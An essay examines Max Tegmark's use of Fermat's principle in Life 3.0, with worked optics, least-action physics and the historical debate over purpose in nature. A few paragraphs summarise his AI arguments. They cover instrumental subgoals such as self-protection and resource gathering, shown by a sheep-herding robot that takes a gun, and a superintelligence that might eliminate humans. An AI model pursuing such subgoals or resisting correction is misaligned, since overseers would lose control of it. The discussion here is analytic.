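# Fermat's principle and the origin of goals in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

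## What does Life 3.0 say about light and goals?

Fermat's principle is the rule in optics that light going from one point to another takes the path that needs the least time. Physicists now word it more carefully, because in some arrangements of mirrors and lenses the time is not the least. The French mathematician Pierre de Fermat proposed it in the seventeenth century, and people have argued ever since over whether it lets purpose into physics, because it explains a ray's path partly by where the ray ends up. In *Life 3.0*, Max Tegmark (2017) draws on the principle to argue that goal-oriented behavior in animals, people and machines is ultimately rooted in the laws of physics.

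Tegmark is a professor of physics at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which works on the risks of powerful technologies. His research has ranged from cosmology through the foundations of quantum mechanics to AI, according to the podcast Mindscape. *Life 3.0* is a popular book about the long-term future of AI, and its title refers to life that can design both its hardware and its software.

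The first chapter has a table of definitions, because Tegmark thinks many quarrels about AI come from people using the same words for different things. The table defines teleology as the explanation of things by their goals or purposes rather than by their causes. It defines goal-oriented behavior as "behavior more easily explained via its effect than via its cause", and anything that exhibits such behavior has a goal. A thing doesn't need desires, plans or awareness to have a goal in this sense, so a mousetrap can have the goal of catching mice. Whether something has a goal depends on which of the two explanations is easier to give.

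### The ball, the lifeguard and the ray

Tegmark opens Chapter 7, "Goals", by remarking that the most difficult controversies over AI are about whether to give machines goals, whose goals those should be, and whether a machine would keep them as it grew smarter. He first considers where goals came from, starting with a soccer player who kicks the winning shot. Newton's laws of motion give the most economical explanation of the ball's behavior, as a reaction to the kick. For the player, it is far more economical to say that she has the goal of maximizing her team's score than to describe atoms pushing each other around. But the early universe contained only particles bouncing around with no apparent goals, so Tegmark has to explain how behavior like the player's arose from them.

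Tegmark compares a ray of light to a lifeguard rescuing a swimmer. The lifeguard runs a bit further along the sand than a straight line would take her, because she is faster there, and turns slightly as she enters the water. Tegmark writes that we naturally interpret her route as goal-oriented, since she is "deliberately choosing the optimal one" out of all possible routes. A ray of light also bends when it enters water, and it too minimizes the travel time to its destination.

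Tegmark writes that the lifeguard chooses a path, but he never says the light ray chooses anything, only that it bends and minimizes. He does use the language of purpose in the caption to figure 7.1, where the ray bends "to reach its destination as fast as possible". In the next paragraph, he describes nature as choosing. Physicists have discovered, he writes, that all the laws of classical physics (roughly, physics before quantum theory) can be reformulated in a way like Fermat's. Among the ways nature "could choose" to do something, it "prefers the optimal way", which typically means making some quantity as small or as large as possible. Each law therefore has two mathematically equivalent descriptions, one in which the past causes the future and another in which nature optimizes something. Introductory courses usually leave out the optimizing version because the mathematics is tougher,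 but he finds it "more elegant and profound".

We call a person's behavior goal-oriented when they are trying to optimize a score, wealth or happiness. Tegmark concludes that if nature itself is trying to optimize something, it is no surprise that goal-oriented behavior can emerge, because it was "hardwired in from the start, in the very laws of physics".

Set out in order, the argument has four steps:

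1. Light minimizes its travel time.
2. All the laws of classical physics have an optimizing form, equivalent to the causal one.
3. So nature is trying to optimize something.
4. So it is no wonder that goal-oriented behavior can emerge.

Optics and mechanics can settle steps 1 and 2, but the word "trying" enters only at step 3 and appears in no equation. Tegmark introduces it as a condition ("if nature itself is trying"), and his only support for it is the comparison to a person. In the list of main points at the end of the chapter, he drops the condition and simply traces goals back to physical laws that "involve optimization". Step 4 can also be read in more than one way. It could mean that the laws of physics leave room for goals, which is hard to deny because people have them. It could also make the much bigger claim that goals were in the laws from the beginning, and the word "hardwired"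 suggests this second reading.

The soccer ball is a problem for that bigger claim. Tegmark introduced it as something whose behavior does not appear goal-oriented. Yet the ball obeys Newton's laws, which are classical, so by step 2 its flight optimizes something, just as the ray's path does. If optimizing were enough for having a goal, the ball would have one, and the contrast with the player would disappear. His definition prevents this because it depends on which explanation is easier, and the ball's flight is easier to explain by the kick. But the same definition then counts against step 3. If the optimizing versions of the laws have the tougher mathematics, it is hard to see how most of nature's behavior could be more easily explained by its effect. Tegmark does claim elegance and profundity for those versions, but his definition concerns only ease of explanation. Light is probably his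 best case, because "it takes the quickest way" is a very short explanation of the bend.

### From entropy to AI

The chapter then leaves the light ray and turns to entropy, a measure of disorder. Tegmark writes that nature "strives to maximize" entropy, and that cold milk in hot coffee moves toward a uniform lukewarm mixture as if toward a goal. He then adds a second, more cheerful tendency, from the physicist Jeremy England. Matter driven by an energy source tends toward arrangements that have absorbed energy well and dissipated it well (turned it from a useful form into heat). Tegmark presents this too as a goal hardwired into the laws of physics. It doesn't conflict with the growth of disorder because, as Erwin Schrödinger pointed out in the 1940s, a living thing can keep its own entropy low as long as it raises the entropy around it by more.

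Tegmark calls replication an instrumental goal, a subgoal that serves the more fundamental goal of dissipation, because an arrangement of particles that copies itself makes more absorbers of energy. Sugar spilled on a kitchen floor can hold its chemical energy for years, but ants that find it will quickly dissipate that energy. Once copying has begun, Darwinian evolution favors the best copiers, and to an observer, living things then seem to have replication as their goal.

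Organisms have limited information, time and hardware for thinking, so they cannot work out in every situation which action would leave the most offspring. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon called this bounded rationality. Organisms therefore evolved rules of thumb, such as eating when hungry, which people experience as feelings. People act to satisfy these feelings rather than to spread their genes, which is why they can use contraceptives and drink diet soda. Tegmark concludes that human behavior, strictly speaking, has no single well-defined goal.

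Tegmark then turns to machines and the other things people make by rearranging matter to serve their own ends. His table lists about 100 billion tons of concrete and 20 billion of steel, compared with 400 billion each for bacteria and plants and 0.4 billion for human bodies. Tegmark argues that evolved things all share the ultimate goal of replication, whereas designed things can have almost any goal, including opposite ones. For example, stoves heat food while refrigerators cool it, and some chess programs play to win while others compete in tournaments at losing. In this sense the universe "keeps getting more teleological". The chapter then returns to its opening problem. If people build a superintelligence, an AI with general abilities far beyond the human level, they will have to make it learn their goals, adopt them, and retain them as it improves itself. Tegmark considers all three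 problems unsolved.

### How much rests on the light ray

Very little of what the chapter says about AI depends on the passage about light. The clearest example is the heat-seeking missile, which Tegmark first uses in chapter 1, long before he mentions Fermat, to argue against the idea that machines cannot have goals. He says the simplest explanation of the missile's behavior is that it has the goal of hitting its target, and that a person it was chasing would not care whether it was conscious. That argument depends only on the definition of goal-oriented behavior.

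Tegmark's argument about the subgoals of a capable AI also does not depend on where goals originally came from. He starts from a goal the machine already has and reasons to the means of reaching it. He follows the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that almost any ultimate goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself, gather resources and learn about its surroundings. He illustrates this with a robot that scores points only for bringing sheep safely to the barn before a wolf eats them. The robot does better if it avoids a bomb on the path, explores until it finds a shortcut, and picks up a potion that makes it faster and a gun that stops the wolf, although nobody gave it a goal of surviving or owning things.

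The chapter ends with a worry about defining an ultimate goal for a superintelligence. One approach would be to score every possible arrangement of the universe's particles for goodness. But there are more than a googolplex of arrangements (a 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros), and most contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences offer no guide to scoring them. Goals defined only by physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, would stay well defined however intelligent the AI became, but Tegmark sees no reason to think that any of them would protect humanity. Humans look to him like a historical accident, not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics, so an AI pursuing such a goal could probably do better by eliminating them. This is a little at odds with the opening of the chapter. If the laws of physics had supplied a goal worth adopting, Tegmark could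 have used it here, but he instead remarks that entropy is hardly something we would want an AI to call goodness.

Life 3.0 presents one continuous history of goals, from matter "seemingly intent on" dissipation through replication and human feelings to machines. That continuity depends on the passage about light. The facts about dissipation come from thermodynamics, but the passage on light justifies calling a physical tendency a goal. Without that justification, replication would no longer be a subgoal of anything. Goals would begin with organisms, and the universe would have become teleological at some point instead of starting out that way and becoming more so.

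Tegmark's earlier paper, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), supports this. It makes most of the same case about AI, often in sentences that the book reuses. It covers the subgoals, the doubt about whether an AI would retain its goals, the difficulty of defining an ultimate goal and the description of humans as a historical accident. It also includes the thought experiment in which an AI told to maximize the number of souls in heaven discovers that there are no souls. But the paper does not mention light rays or Fermat's principle, and it does not claim that nature tries to optimize anything. It also describes entropy more plainly, saying that a closed thermodynamic system "evolves to maximize" it, whereas the book describes nature as striving to do so.

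The two texts also differ slightly on where human goals come from. In 2014 Tegmark wrote that the only reason humans have any preferences at all is that humans are the solution to an evolutionary optimization problem. The book repeats the sentence but changes "is" to "may be". The change could be ordinary caution, but it also fits his later view that goals ultimately originate in physics rather than evolution.

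### The 2025 interview

Tegmark returned to the subject in September 2025 in Theories of Everything's *Physics Absorbed Artificial Intelligence & (Maybe) Consciousness*, a long conversation with the podcast's host, Curt Jaimungal. The episode description, Theories of Everything's *Max Tegmark*, lists a segment of about twelve minutes on Fermat's principle, entropy and the physics of goals. A written summary, Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark Says Physics Just Swallowed AI*, paraphrases what he said, so the wording below may not be his.

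By that account, he kept the definition and the comparison with a rescue. He treated the causal and goal-oriented explanations as both valid. Light bends in water because of complicated interactions, and it also takes the path of least time. He then connected this to AI more directly than the book does. A trained system's goal takes the form of a loss function that training minimizes or a reward function that it maximizes, and goals range from simple ones, such as refraction, to complex ones, such as creating art. If Video Highlight has this right, he attributed a goal to the ray, which the book never quite does. The summary also credits the physicist Richard Feynman with the remark that all known laws of physics except one, which it does not name, derive from an optimization principle.

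The ranking of life's goals also seems to have changed. In the book, dissipation is fundamental and replication is a means to it, whereas in the summary, the primary goal of living things is to keep their own entropy low, and the disorder they cause around them is a side effect.

Tegmark departed most sharply from the book's 2017 definition of a goal when he discussed language models. He objected that companies claim to give their models good goals when they have only modified behavior through rewards and punishments. He also distinguished having goals from being able to model someone else's, as an actor does. The 2017 definition leaves little room for that distinction because it equates having a goal with exhibiting goal-oriented behavior. It could accommodate the distinction by counting behavior in every circumstance, including those that training never covered, much as an actor's own goals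 show after the play is over. Tegmark recommended that physicists and mathematicians study how training works to find out what goals these systems really have.

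## Does light take the fastest path, and how?

Tegmark's ray starts at a point in the air and ends at a point under water. It travels in a straight line within each of them, so the only open question is where it crosses the surface. Suppose it starts at a height a, ends at a depth b and a distance d to the side, and crosses the surface at a distance x along. If light moves at speed v₁ in air and v₂ in water, the trip takes a time

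T(x) = √(a² + x²) / v₁ + √(b² + (d − x)²) / v₂

Moving the crossing point further along makes the path in air longer and the path in water shorter. At the fastest crossing the two effects cancel, so a very small shift makes no difference to the total. In the language of calculus, the derivative of T is zero there:

x / (v₁√(a² + x²)) − (d − x) / (v₂√(b² + (d − x)²)) = 0

The fraction x/√(a² + x²) is the sine of θ₁, the angle between the ray in air and a line perpendicular to the surface. In the same way, (d − x)/√(b² + (d − x)²) is the sine of θ₂, the angle in water. The condition therefore becomes

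sin θ₁ / sin θ₂ = v₁ / v₂

This is Snell's law, the standard law of refraction. For air and water, the ratio of the speeds is about 1.333, the refractive index of water. T has only one flat point and rises on either side of it, so no other crossing of a flat surface is as fast, and Tegmark is strictly right in this case.

The same equation gives the point where a lifeguard should enter the sea to reach a swimmer in the least time. The comparison is older than Tegmark's book, and the physicist Michael Fowler credits it to Feynman in *Fermat's Principle of Least Time*. In the table, the light starts 1 m above the water's surface and ends 1 m below it and 1 m to the side. The lifeguard starts 30 m from the waterline, and the swimmer is 30 m out and 30 m along the beach.

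| | Light | Lifeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Speed before and after crossing | 300,000 and 225,000 km/s | 6 and 1.5 m/s |
| Crossing point on the straight line | 0.500 m along | 15 m along |
| Time by the straight line | 8.701 nanoseconds | 28.0 seconds |
| Fastest crossing point | 0.589 m along | 25.1 m along |
| Time by the fastest route | 8.679 nanoseconds | 26.8 seconds |
| Angles before and after crossing | 30.5° and 22.4° | 39.9° and 9.2° |

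The lifeguard saves about 4 percent of her time by bending her route, while light saves only a quarter of a percent, because water slows her much more than it slows light. She doesn't have to be very exact, because missing the best entry point by a meter loses her only about a hundredth of a second. By comparison, moving a meter toward it from the straight-line entry point would save her about a fifth of a second. The time hardly changes near the fastest route because the derivative of the time with respect to the entry point is zero there. Light follows the fastest route because the time changes so little near it.

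The calculation assumes that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton thought of light as a stream of particles, which would have to speed up on entering water to bend this way, like a ball rolling down a step. The sines would still have a constant ratio, but the bent path would no longer be the fastest. Nobody could check until the nineteenth century, when measurements showed that light slows down in water.

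### How the light gets there

Light can't estimate its two speeds and choose a route in advance, as a lifeguard can, but it doesn't need to because it is a wave and spreads out in every direction.

In *Treatise on Light*, the Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens gave an early version of this explanation, which he presented to the Royal Academy of Science in Paris in 1678. He treated every point on an advancing wavefront as the source of a new small wave, and these small waves together form the next wavefront. When a straight wavefront meets the water at a slant, one end enters first and slows down while the other is still moving faster through the air, so the wavefront turns. If the two ends reach the surface a distance L apart, the late end travels L sin θ₁ through air in the time that the early end travels L sin θ₂ through water. The ratio of these distances equals the ratio of the speeds,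 which gives Snell's law again without any assumption about where the light will end up.

Waves also explain why the travel time matters. Fowler imagines light going from A to B along every path that is straight in air and straight in water, crossing the surface at any point. Waves that take different times arrive at different stages of their cycle. He represents each wave by an arrow whose direction shows its stage, and lays the arrows end to end to find the total wave at B. Near the fastest path, the times are almost equal, so the arrows point in almost the same direction and add up to a long arrow. Further away, the direction changes more and more quickly from one path to the next, so the arrows curl into a spiral that adds almost nothing to the total.

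Only a small region around the fastest point contributes much to the light that arrives. For the green light in the table (wavelength 500 nanometers), waves that cross within about half a millimeter of that point arrive within half a cycle of the fastest wave. At the straight-line crossing, 9 centimeters away, moving the path by less than two thousandths of a millimeter turns a crest into a trough, so neighboring paths cancel one another.

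There is good evidence that the waves go everywhere. In the early nineteenth century the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson, who doubted the wave theory, worked out that it implied a bright spot in the middle of a sphere's shadow, because the waves skirting the edge would all arrive there in step. He thought this was absurd, but his colleague François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. Light passing through a narrow gap shows that the cancellation is real too. If a screen blocks everything except a gap much narrower than half a millimeter around the fastest crossing, the light beyond the gap fans out instead of forming a sharper ray, because too few neighboring paths remain to cancel the light going in other directions.

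Feynman applied this picture to quantum physics, where light arrives in single particles called photons. In his account, every possible path still contributes an arrow, but the square of the total arrow's length now gives the probability that a photon arrives at B. As before, the fastest path is special because nearby paths take almost the same time, so their arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up.

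The waves also reach many places besides B. A lamp above a swimming pool lights the whole floor, and every point on the floor has its own fastest path from the lamp. When Tegmark writes that a ray bends to reach "its destination", the destination is a point somebody picked to ask how light gets there. Light always follows the same rule for adding up waves, but the lifeguard is heading for a particular swimmer, and her route depends on what she wants. Richer (2021), in *Will AI create a new form of life?*, points out that a person who wanted exercise would take a different route between the same two points.

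### The longest route in a round mirror

If waves add up wherever neighboring paths take nearly equal times, then light's travel time only has to be stationary, not the least possible. A time is stationary when a slight change in the path doesn't affect it to first order. This is true of a minimum, like the bottom of a valley, and also of a maximum, like the top of a hill.

For example, a lamp and a receiver might sit inside a circular mirror with a radius of 1 m, on a diameter and half a meter either side of the center. Light can reach the receiver by reflecting off a point on the mirror equidistant from both, where it arrives and leaves at equal angles. That route is 2.24 m long, the longest possible with a single reflection. Reflecting off any point to the left or right would give a shorter route, and the shortest, by way of either end of the diameter, is 2.00 m. Light takes the 2.00 m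 route too, going straight to the mirror and back along the diameter, because the time is also stationary there, but it takes none of the routes in between.

Fowler notes that an elliptical mirror with a light source at one focus reflects all the light to the other focus by routes of the same length. One such ellipse, with the lamp and the receiver as its foci, touches the round mirror at the midway point. The round mirror lies inside this ellipse except where they touch, so all its other routes are shorter, apart from the matching one on the opposite side. A flat mirror touching at the same point lies outside the ellipse, so all its other routes are longer. The ray by way of the midway point is the same in all three mirrors, but whether it is the fastest reflected route depends on the shape of the rest of the mirror. It is the fastest in the flat mirror, ties with all the others in the elliptical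 one, and is the slowest in the round one.

The 2.24 m route is the longest only among paths made of two straight stretches, since a wiggle in either stretch would make it longer. *When action is not least* (Gray and Taylor, 2007) lists many textbooks that wrongly say a ray's travel time can be a true maximum. The route in the round mirror is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, which is the highest point on the way between two valleys and the lowest on the way between two peaks.

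Step 1 of Tegmark's argument, that light minimizes its travel time, is therefore true of the water in his example but not of light in general. The travel time is always stationary, but that is harder to describe as an achievement. A lifeguard trying to save a swimmer would have no reason to look for a route whose time was merely stationary.

### The action

Step 2 extends the claim from light to all the laws of classical physics. In mechanics, the action takes the place of travel time. The action is the kinetic energy (the energy of movement) minus the potential energy (the energy an object has because of its position, such as its height), added up over the duration of the motion.

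Suppose a 1 kg ball goes straight up and lands two seconds later. By Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, it rises 4.9 m. Its action is about −32 joule-seconds, the lowest of any path that returns it to the ground in two seconds. If it had stayed on the ground for that time, its action would have been 0. Rising adds potential energy, which lowers the action, but rising higher in the same time takes more speed, and the extra kinetic energy raises the action. If the ball had gone twice as high in the same two seconds, the two effects would have canceled and the action would again have been 0.

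Feynman, in *A special lecture*, a chapter of his *Lectures on Physics*, derives Newton's law from this principle. He starts with the true path x(t) and adds a small deviation η(t). The deviation has to be zero at the beginning and at the end, because all the paths under comparison must start and finish at the same places and times. After some rearranging, the first-order change in the action is

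δS = ∫ [−m(d²x/dt²) − V′(x)] η(t) dt

where m is the mass and V′(x) is the rate at which the potential energy changes with position. If the action is stationary, this integral has to be zero for every possible deviation, including one that is zero except for a blip at a single moment. So the bracket must be zero at every moment. Since −V′(x) is the force, that gives force = mass × acceleration. A rule about the whole flight has turned into a rule about each instant of it.

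The explanation for light works here too. In quantum mechanics, a particle also has a wave, and each path's action sets the direction of its arrow. Only the paths near one of stationary action reinforce one another, and for something as heavy as a ball, these paths are so close together that we see a single path.

Newton's mechanics, electromagnetism and relativity also have a form like Fermat's, but the quantity involved is not always one that anyone would think worth saving. Feynman says that physicists find the right action for a new case by trial and error, and that "you just have to fiddle around with the equations that you know" until they fit. Kinetic minus potential energy no longer works for particles moving close to the speed of light, and a charged particle in a magnetic field needs a further term. In a uniform field, a charged particle can move in a circle at constant speed, which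 is not the quickest way between two points on the circle. Elsayed (2013) proposed a least-time rule for systems other than light in *A Generalization of Fermat's Principle for Classical and Quantum Systems*, but had to count this case as an exception. Tegmark writes that nature "prefers the optimal way", but physicists worked out what counts as optimal from the way things already move.

The action also doesn't always fit Tegmark's description of a quantity made as small or as large as possible. Gray and Taylor show that for a particle moving along a line, the action in its usual form, kinetic minus potential energy, is never a maximum, and over long enough stretches is often not a minimum either. For a ball thrown without air resistance, it is always a minimum. For a weight bouncing on a spring, it is a minimum only over stretches shorter than half a cycle. Over longer stretches it is a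 saddle point, so adding a slow bulge to the motion lowers the action while adding a rapid jitter raises it. The weight obeys Newton's law in the same way before and after the half-cycle mark. The eighteenth-century mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange also thought that the action could be a maximum. Gray and Taylor easily found about two dozen texts with the same mistake, and admit that they had made it themselves.

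### Friction

Most of step 2 still holds after these corrections, with "stationary" in place of "optimal". Friction is a bigger problem, because Feynman's derivation works only for conservative forces, which come from a potential energy. Friction and air resistance are not conservative, because they turn the energy of motion into heat. Air slows a real soccer ball, so its path does not make the ordinary action stationary. This is awkward for *Life 3.0*, because the chapter goes straight from the light ray to dissipation, which the ordinary principle leaves out.

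Feynman answers that friction appears only because we ignore microscopic details. If we could follow every molecule of the ball and the air, we would find only conservative forces, and the principle would hold for all the molecules together. Tegmark could give the same answer, and I think most physicists would accept it. But he would then have to limit his claim that every classical law has an optimizing form to the fundamental laws, since the laws of friction and drag are classical too.

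Galley (2012), in *The classical mechanics of non-conservative systems*, found a way to include friction directly. He traced the difficulty to the fixed end point. The usual principle asks for the path between a given start and a given finish, whereas a real system's path follows from its starting state alone. This difference is usually harmless, but Galley considered two linked oscillators, such as two weights on springs, and eliminated one from the action to describe the other alone. The resulting equation made the remaining oscillator's motion depend on its future as well as its past. It also failed to describe any steady loss of energy, even though an oscillator linked to very many others should lose energy to them.

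Galley writes down two copies of the path. Both begin in the same known state and must agree at the final time, but where they meet is not fixed in advance. An extra term links the copies and represents forces such as friction. After finding the condition for the action to be stationary, he sets the two copies equal, which gives the single real path. This method recovers the correct equations for drag proportional to speed and for drag proportional to speed squared, which is closer to the drag on a fast ball in air. Virga (2014), in *Comment on "Classical Mechanics of Nonconservative Systems"*, replied that a slight extension of a nineteenth-century method of Lord Rayleigh's could also handle general forces of this kind.

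Galley's version extends the action principle to friction, but it is much less like a lifeguard. It no longer has a fixed end point, so the motion has no destination. It also doesn't rank the possible paths. In the drag example, the new action is zero for every path on which the two copies coincide, including paths the ball could never follow. The real path can be identified only from how the action changes when the copies are pulled slightly apart.

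*Hamiltonian treatment of non-conservative systems* (Aykroyd, Bourgoin and Le Poncin-Lafitte, 2025) extends Galley's method and shows that it can handle virtually any classical problem in which a starting state determines what happens next. This result is the best support for Tegmark's word "all", but it also makes step 2 less impressive. If virtually any law of motion can take this form, including laws our universe doesn't follow, then the fact that ours can tells us very little about any goal nature might have.

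## Does a least-time law mean that nature has aims?

Step 3 of Tegmark's argument goes from "we can describe nature as optimizing" to "nature is trying to optimize". Both this move and the main objection to it are much older than his book. In *Fermat a C. de la Chambre*, dated 1 January 1662, Fermat hoped to end an old quarrel with René Descartes over refraction by offering a peace that both sides would find to their advantage. Descartes had been dead for twelve years, but *La correspondance Clerselier-Fermat à la lumière des polémiques sur la Dioptrique* (Agostini, 2019) recounts how his friend and first editor, Claude Clerselier, had taken up his side. In *Clerselier a Fermat*, dated 6 May, Clerselier accepted the peace, then listed everything that a slightly zealous follower of Descartes might still say.

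He first objected that Fermat's principle, that nature always acts by the shortest and simplest ways, was "moral" and not physical. In his view, a ray moves because of the force in it and the condition of the bodies it meets. If the principle made nature act, he argued, nature would need knowledge, but it acts "without foresight, without choice" and by necessity. He also asked why nature should save time instead of distance. In the earlier example of air and water, the bent path takes light about 0.02 nanoseconds less than the straight path but is about 6 millimeters longer. A lifeguard has an obvious reason to care more about time, but it is hard to think of one for light.

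Clerselier's best argument is that once the ray reaches the water, saving time gives it no reason to head in one direction over another, because all the points in the water at a given distance from where it enters take equally long to reach. To pick the right direction, he wrote, the ray would have to remember where it had started and that it had orders to find the quickest way to a particular point. A lifeguard does remember these things, but the ray's new direction depends only on the angle at which it arrives and light's speeds in air and water.

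Clerselier was wrong about the physics, because he followed Descartes in thinking that light passes more easily through water than through air. But his objection to purpose in nature doesn't depend on that mistake. Fermat answered on 21 May that he had never claimed to know nature's secrets and had only offered some help from geometry. He was willing to give up the physics if he could keep the geometrical problem of finding the quickest path through two media. He lost very little by giving up the physics, since the quickest path is the same whether or not anything is trying to follow it.

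Clerselier had ended his own letter with a compromise. He wrote that since nature always does what the forces in it make it do, any route it takes is the shortest and quickest possible given all the causes. In that sense the principle is true of every possible motion, so we can't learn from it what nature prefers.

### Nature's expenses

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought Fermat was right to reason from ends. He believed that everything in nature has two explanations, one by efficient causes (what brings a thing about) and one by final causes (the end for which it happens). He called these the kingdoms of power and of wisdom, and held that they never conflict because God arranged the causes to serve the ends. He also thought that looking for ends was a good way to find laws. *The principle of least action and teleological explanation in physics* (Glick, 2023) quotes a passage in which he suspected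 that Descartes would never have found the law of refraction by his own method without hearing of Snell's discovery in Holland.

Reasoning from ends can certainly be useful, but it can also lead to the right law from a mistaken premise. Pierre Louis Maupertuis, like Clerselier, saw no reason for nature to save time rather than distance. He also believed, with Newton, that light speeds up in water, which would mean that the bent path is not the quickest. In 1744 he proposed that nature saves a quantity he called action, the mass times the speed times the distance, added up along the path. (The modern action came later.) For light crossing the surface at x, leaving out the mass, his action is

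v₁√(a² + x²) + v₂√(b² + (d − x)²)

and it is smallest where v₁ sin θ₁ = v₂ sin θ₂. If light were a third faster in water, this would give exactly the bend that Fermat's principle gives for light that is a quarter slower. The same ray saves time on one theory and action on the other, so the bend alone can't show what nature is saving, if it is saving anything.

Maupertuis called the action "the true expense of Nature" and credited the Creator with minimizing it, so in his account the aim belongs to the Creator. Tegmark's argument has no Creator, so the aim has to belong to nature itself, which Clerselier thought impossible.

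In *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Veldman (2023) argues that mathematics did more than philosophy to defeat Maupertuis's picture of action as an expense. An expense should have a meaningful zero, and spending should differ from being paid. But Leonhard Euler, who had supported Maupertuis, noticed that the sign of the action makes no difference and that its absolute level may have no meaning. The modern action has the same problem. The ball in the earlier example had an action of about −32 joule-seconds. Measuring its height from the bottom of a 10-meter well would change that to about −228 without changing the ball's flight.

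The action's arbitrary zero might not bother someone who thinks of nature as having preferences instead of a budget, since a person's preferences don't need a zero either. The action's sign is a more serious problem. Someone who wants as much money as possible behaves very differently from someone who wants as little as possible, but making the action stationary gives the same equations of motion as making minus the action stationary. We therefore can't tell from the equations whether nature wants less action or more.

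Maupertuis also needed one principle to cover everything, but according to Veldman he ended up with three. For light, nature chose the path with the least action. For collisions, it chose the final velocities that involved the smallest change in action. For bodies at rest, which have no path, it chose the position in which a tiny imaginary movement would take the least action. Euler tried to prove that the principles for light and for bodies at rest were equivalent, but he also described a weighted bar propped against a wall that balances where the relevant quantity is greatest. Critics cited the concave mirror as another counterexample. Veldman doubts that the mirror alone was decisive, because a defender could have replied that nature takes the minimum wherever there is one. That reply would have meant giving up the claim to cover everything.

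Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who did the most to make the principle useful, regarded it as a result of the laws of mechanics, not as a metaphysical principle. *Between Laws and Models* (Butterfield, 2004) quotes William Rowan Hamilton's 1833 complaint that "the quantity pretended to be economized is in fact often lavishly expended".

Max Planck revived the case for the principle around the beginning of the twentieth century. He ranked it highest among physical laws and was impressed that it still held in relativity, since the action has the same value for observers moving at different speeds. But Terekhovich (2015), in *Metaphysics of the Principle of Least Action*, describes Planck as treating final causes as an alternative form of ordinary causation, with neither superior. That supports Tegmark's step 2, that the two descriptions are equivalent, much more than step 3.

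### Butterfield's reply

Butterfield gives an argument against purpose that doesn't assume anything is wrong with final causes in general. He was writing thirteen years before *Life 3.0* and had the whole tradition since Maupertuis in mind. The action principle looks purposeful because it mentions where the motion ends, so that the final position seems to help decide the path. His answer has four parts:

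1. The calculus of variations turns the principle into a set of differential equations, which describe how the motion changes from each moment to the next.
2. In the cases he considers, these equations are equivalent to the principle, so a motion that satisfies one also satisfies the other.
3. To solve the equations, we need only the starting conditions. A system that can move in n independent ways needs n positions and n velocities, just as in Newton's mechanics.
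4. We can therefore regard the starting conditions, together with the equations, as causing or explaining the whole motion, including the value of the action at the end.

The speed at which a ball leaves the ground determines how high it rises, when it lands and what its action is. But to work out its flight from the action principle, we have to include the landing among the facts we start with.

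Butterfield concludes that the reading by efficient causes is "surely just as good" as the reading by final causes. He also calls this a strong reason to reject final causes, which seems to go further than his argument supports. If two descriptions are equivalent, each follows from the other, and Terekhovich points out that we can derive the equations of motion from the action principle just as we can derive the principle from them. Deriving something also doesn't always explain it. For example, we can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall.

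Even so, a tie between the two forms weakens Tegmark's argument. His only evidence that nature is trying to optimize is that its laws have an optimizing form. If the same laws have an equally good form without optimizing, the optimizing form can't be much evidence of trying. He would need another reason to favor it.

### Breaking the tie

The rule that causes come before their effects would favor Butterfield's reading, but it doesn't come from the equations. Terekhovich notes that most physical laws work equally well in both directions of time, so anyone who relies on the rule has to defend it on other grounds.

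Starting conditions also determine a motion more reliably than endpoints do. Suppose a weight on a spring passes through its resting point. It will return there exactly half a cycle later whether the swing is a millimeter wide or ten centimeters, and every such swing has zero action over that time. The endpoints and the action principle therefore leave open the size of the swing, which the starting velocity determines. Starting conditions fail to determine the motion only in exotic cases. Butterfield mentions a 1992 proof that five particles attracting one another by gravity could fly off to infinity in a finite time, after which the equations have no solution. A defender of purpose could still reply that real goals leave things open too, since someone who wants to be home by six may have several ways of getting there.

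A deeper theory could also break the tie by explaining how the optimizing happens, as the wave theory does for light. For mechanics, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem argued in 2018 that Feynman's sum over paths "completely defeats the teleological interpretation" of least action. Glick disagrees. Feynman's paths generally run through an abstract space of possible arrangements, so the interference between them may be only a metaphor, and Feynman seems to have treated them as a tool for prediction. Glick adds that a principle can describe something real even if it follows from a more basic one. His doubts matter less for light, because light waves spread through ordinary space and an experimenter can block some of them and see what changes.

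Tegmark's own definition suggests a different test, based on which explanation is easier, but the answer depends on what we already know. If we know where a ray starts and ends, "it takes the quickest way" is the easier explanation of the bend. If we know only where it starts and which way it points, Snell's law is easier. The same ray would then have a goal for one person and not for another. Tegmark may accept that for everyday purposes, but if having a goal depends partly on who is asking, it would be strange to call it "hardwired" into the laws of physics.

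### Which end is the goal?

If the ray is trying to get somewhere, we should be able to say where. In the earlier example, light went from a lamp at A, above the water, to a point B below it. If we move the lamp to B, light reaches A by the same path in the same time. The lamp distinguishes the two ends, but the formula for the travel time is the same in both directions, so it gives us no more reason to call B the goal than A.

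This argument doesn't rule out a goal. A lifeguard has a goal when she swims out to rescue someone, yet her fastest route to the swimmer would also be her fastest route back if her speeds on sand and in water stayed the same. We know about her goal from other facts, such as why she left her chair. We couldn't tell from the route alone whether she was going to a rescue or returning from one.

B is also only a point that somebody picked. Glick writes that light has no target it is trying to hit, and that B is part of the question we ask about its path. The ray that passes through B continues to a point 2 meters deep and 1.41 meters to the side, and it has taken the quickest path there too. We could call any point along its path the destination. Wherever a ray arrives, we can pick that point afterwards and find that the ray took a path of stationary time, so it can't arrive at the wrong place,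 as a lifeguard can. A lifeguard also changes course if the swimmer drifts, but moving a detector while the light is on its way doesn't change the ray's path.

Glick considers the reply that each point along the path is a smaller goal, the best next step toward B. He answers that these steps are best only in relation to B, and there is nothing good about B. A defender could instead say that the goal is quickness, not any particular place. But this would be an unusual goal, since quickness is a feature of the whole journey and not something the light brings about at the end.

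### Least action without aims

Some philosophers think the action principle reflects something deep about the world and is not just a convenient way to calculate. Terekhovich proposes that all possible paths are real, but in a weaker sense than the actual one. In his view, a system moves along all of them at once in a "possible" realm, and they combine to produce the path we observe. He takes this partly from Feynman's sum over paths and partly from Leibniz, who thought that possible things strive for existence and that those with the most "essence" achieve it.

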